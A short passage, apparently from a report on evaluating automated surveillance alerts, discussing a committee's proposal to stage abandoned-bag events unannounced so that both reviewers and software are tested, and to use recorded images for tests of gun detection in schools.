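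Such a log still leaves out the real events that reviewers dismiss, which staged events would help to find. The Comité d'évaluation wanted staff to leave bags on purpose, and these could test the reviewers as well as the software if nobody told the reviewers which alerts were part of the exercise. Staged events would also make real-looking targets less rare, which might keep reviewers more alert. For guns in schools, the test would have to use recorded images and stop before anyone called the police.
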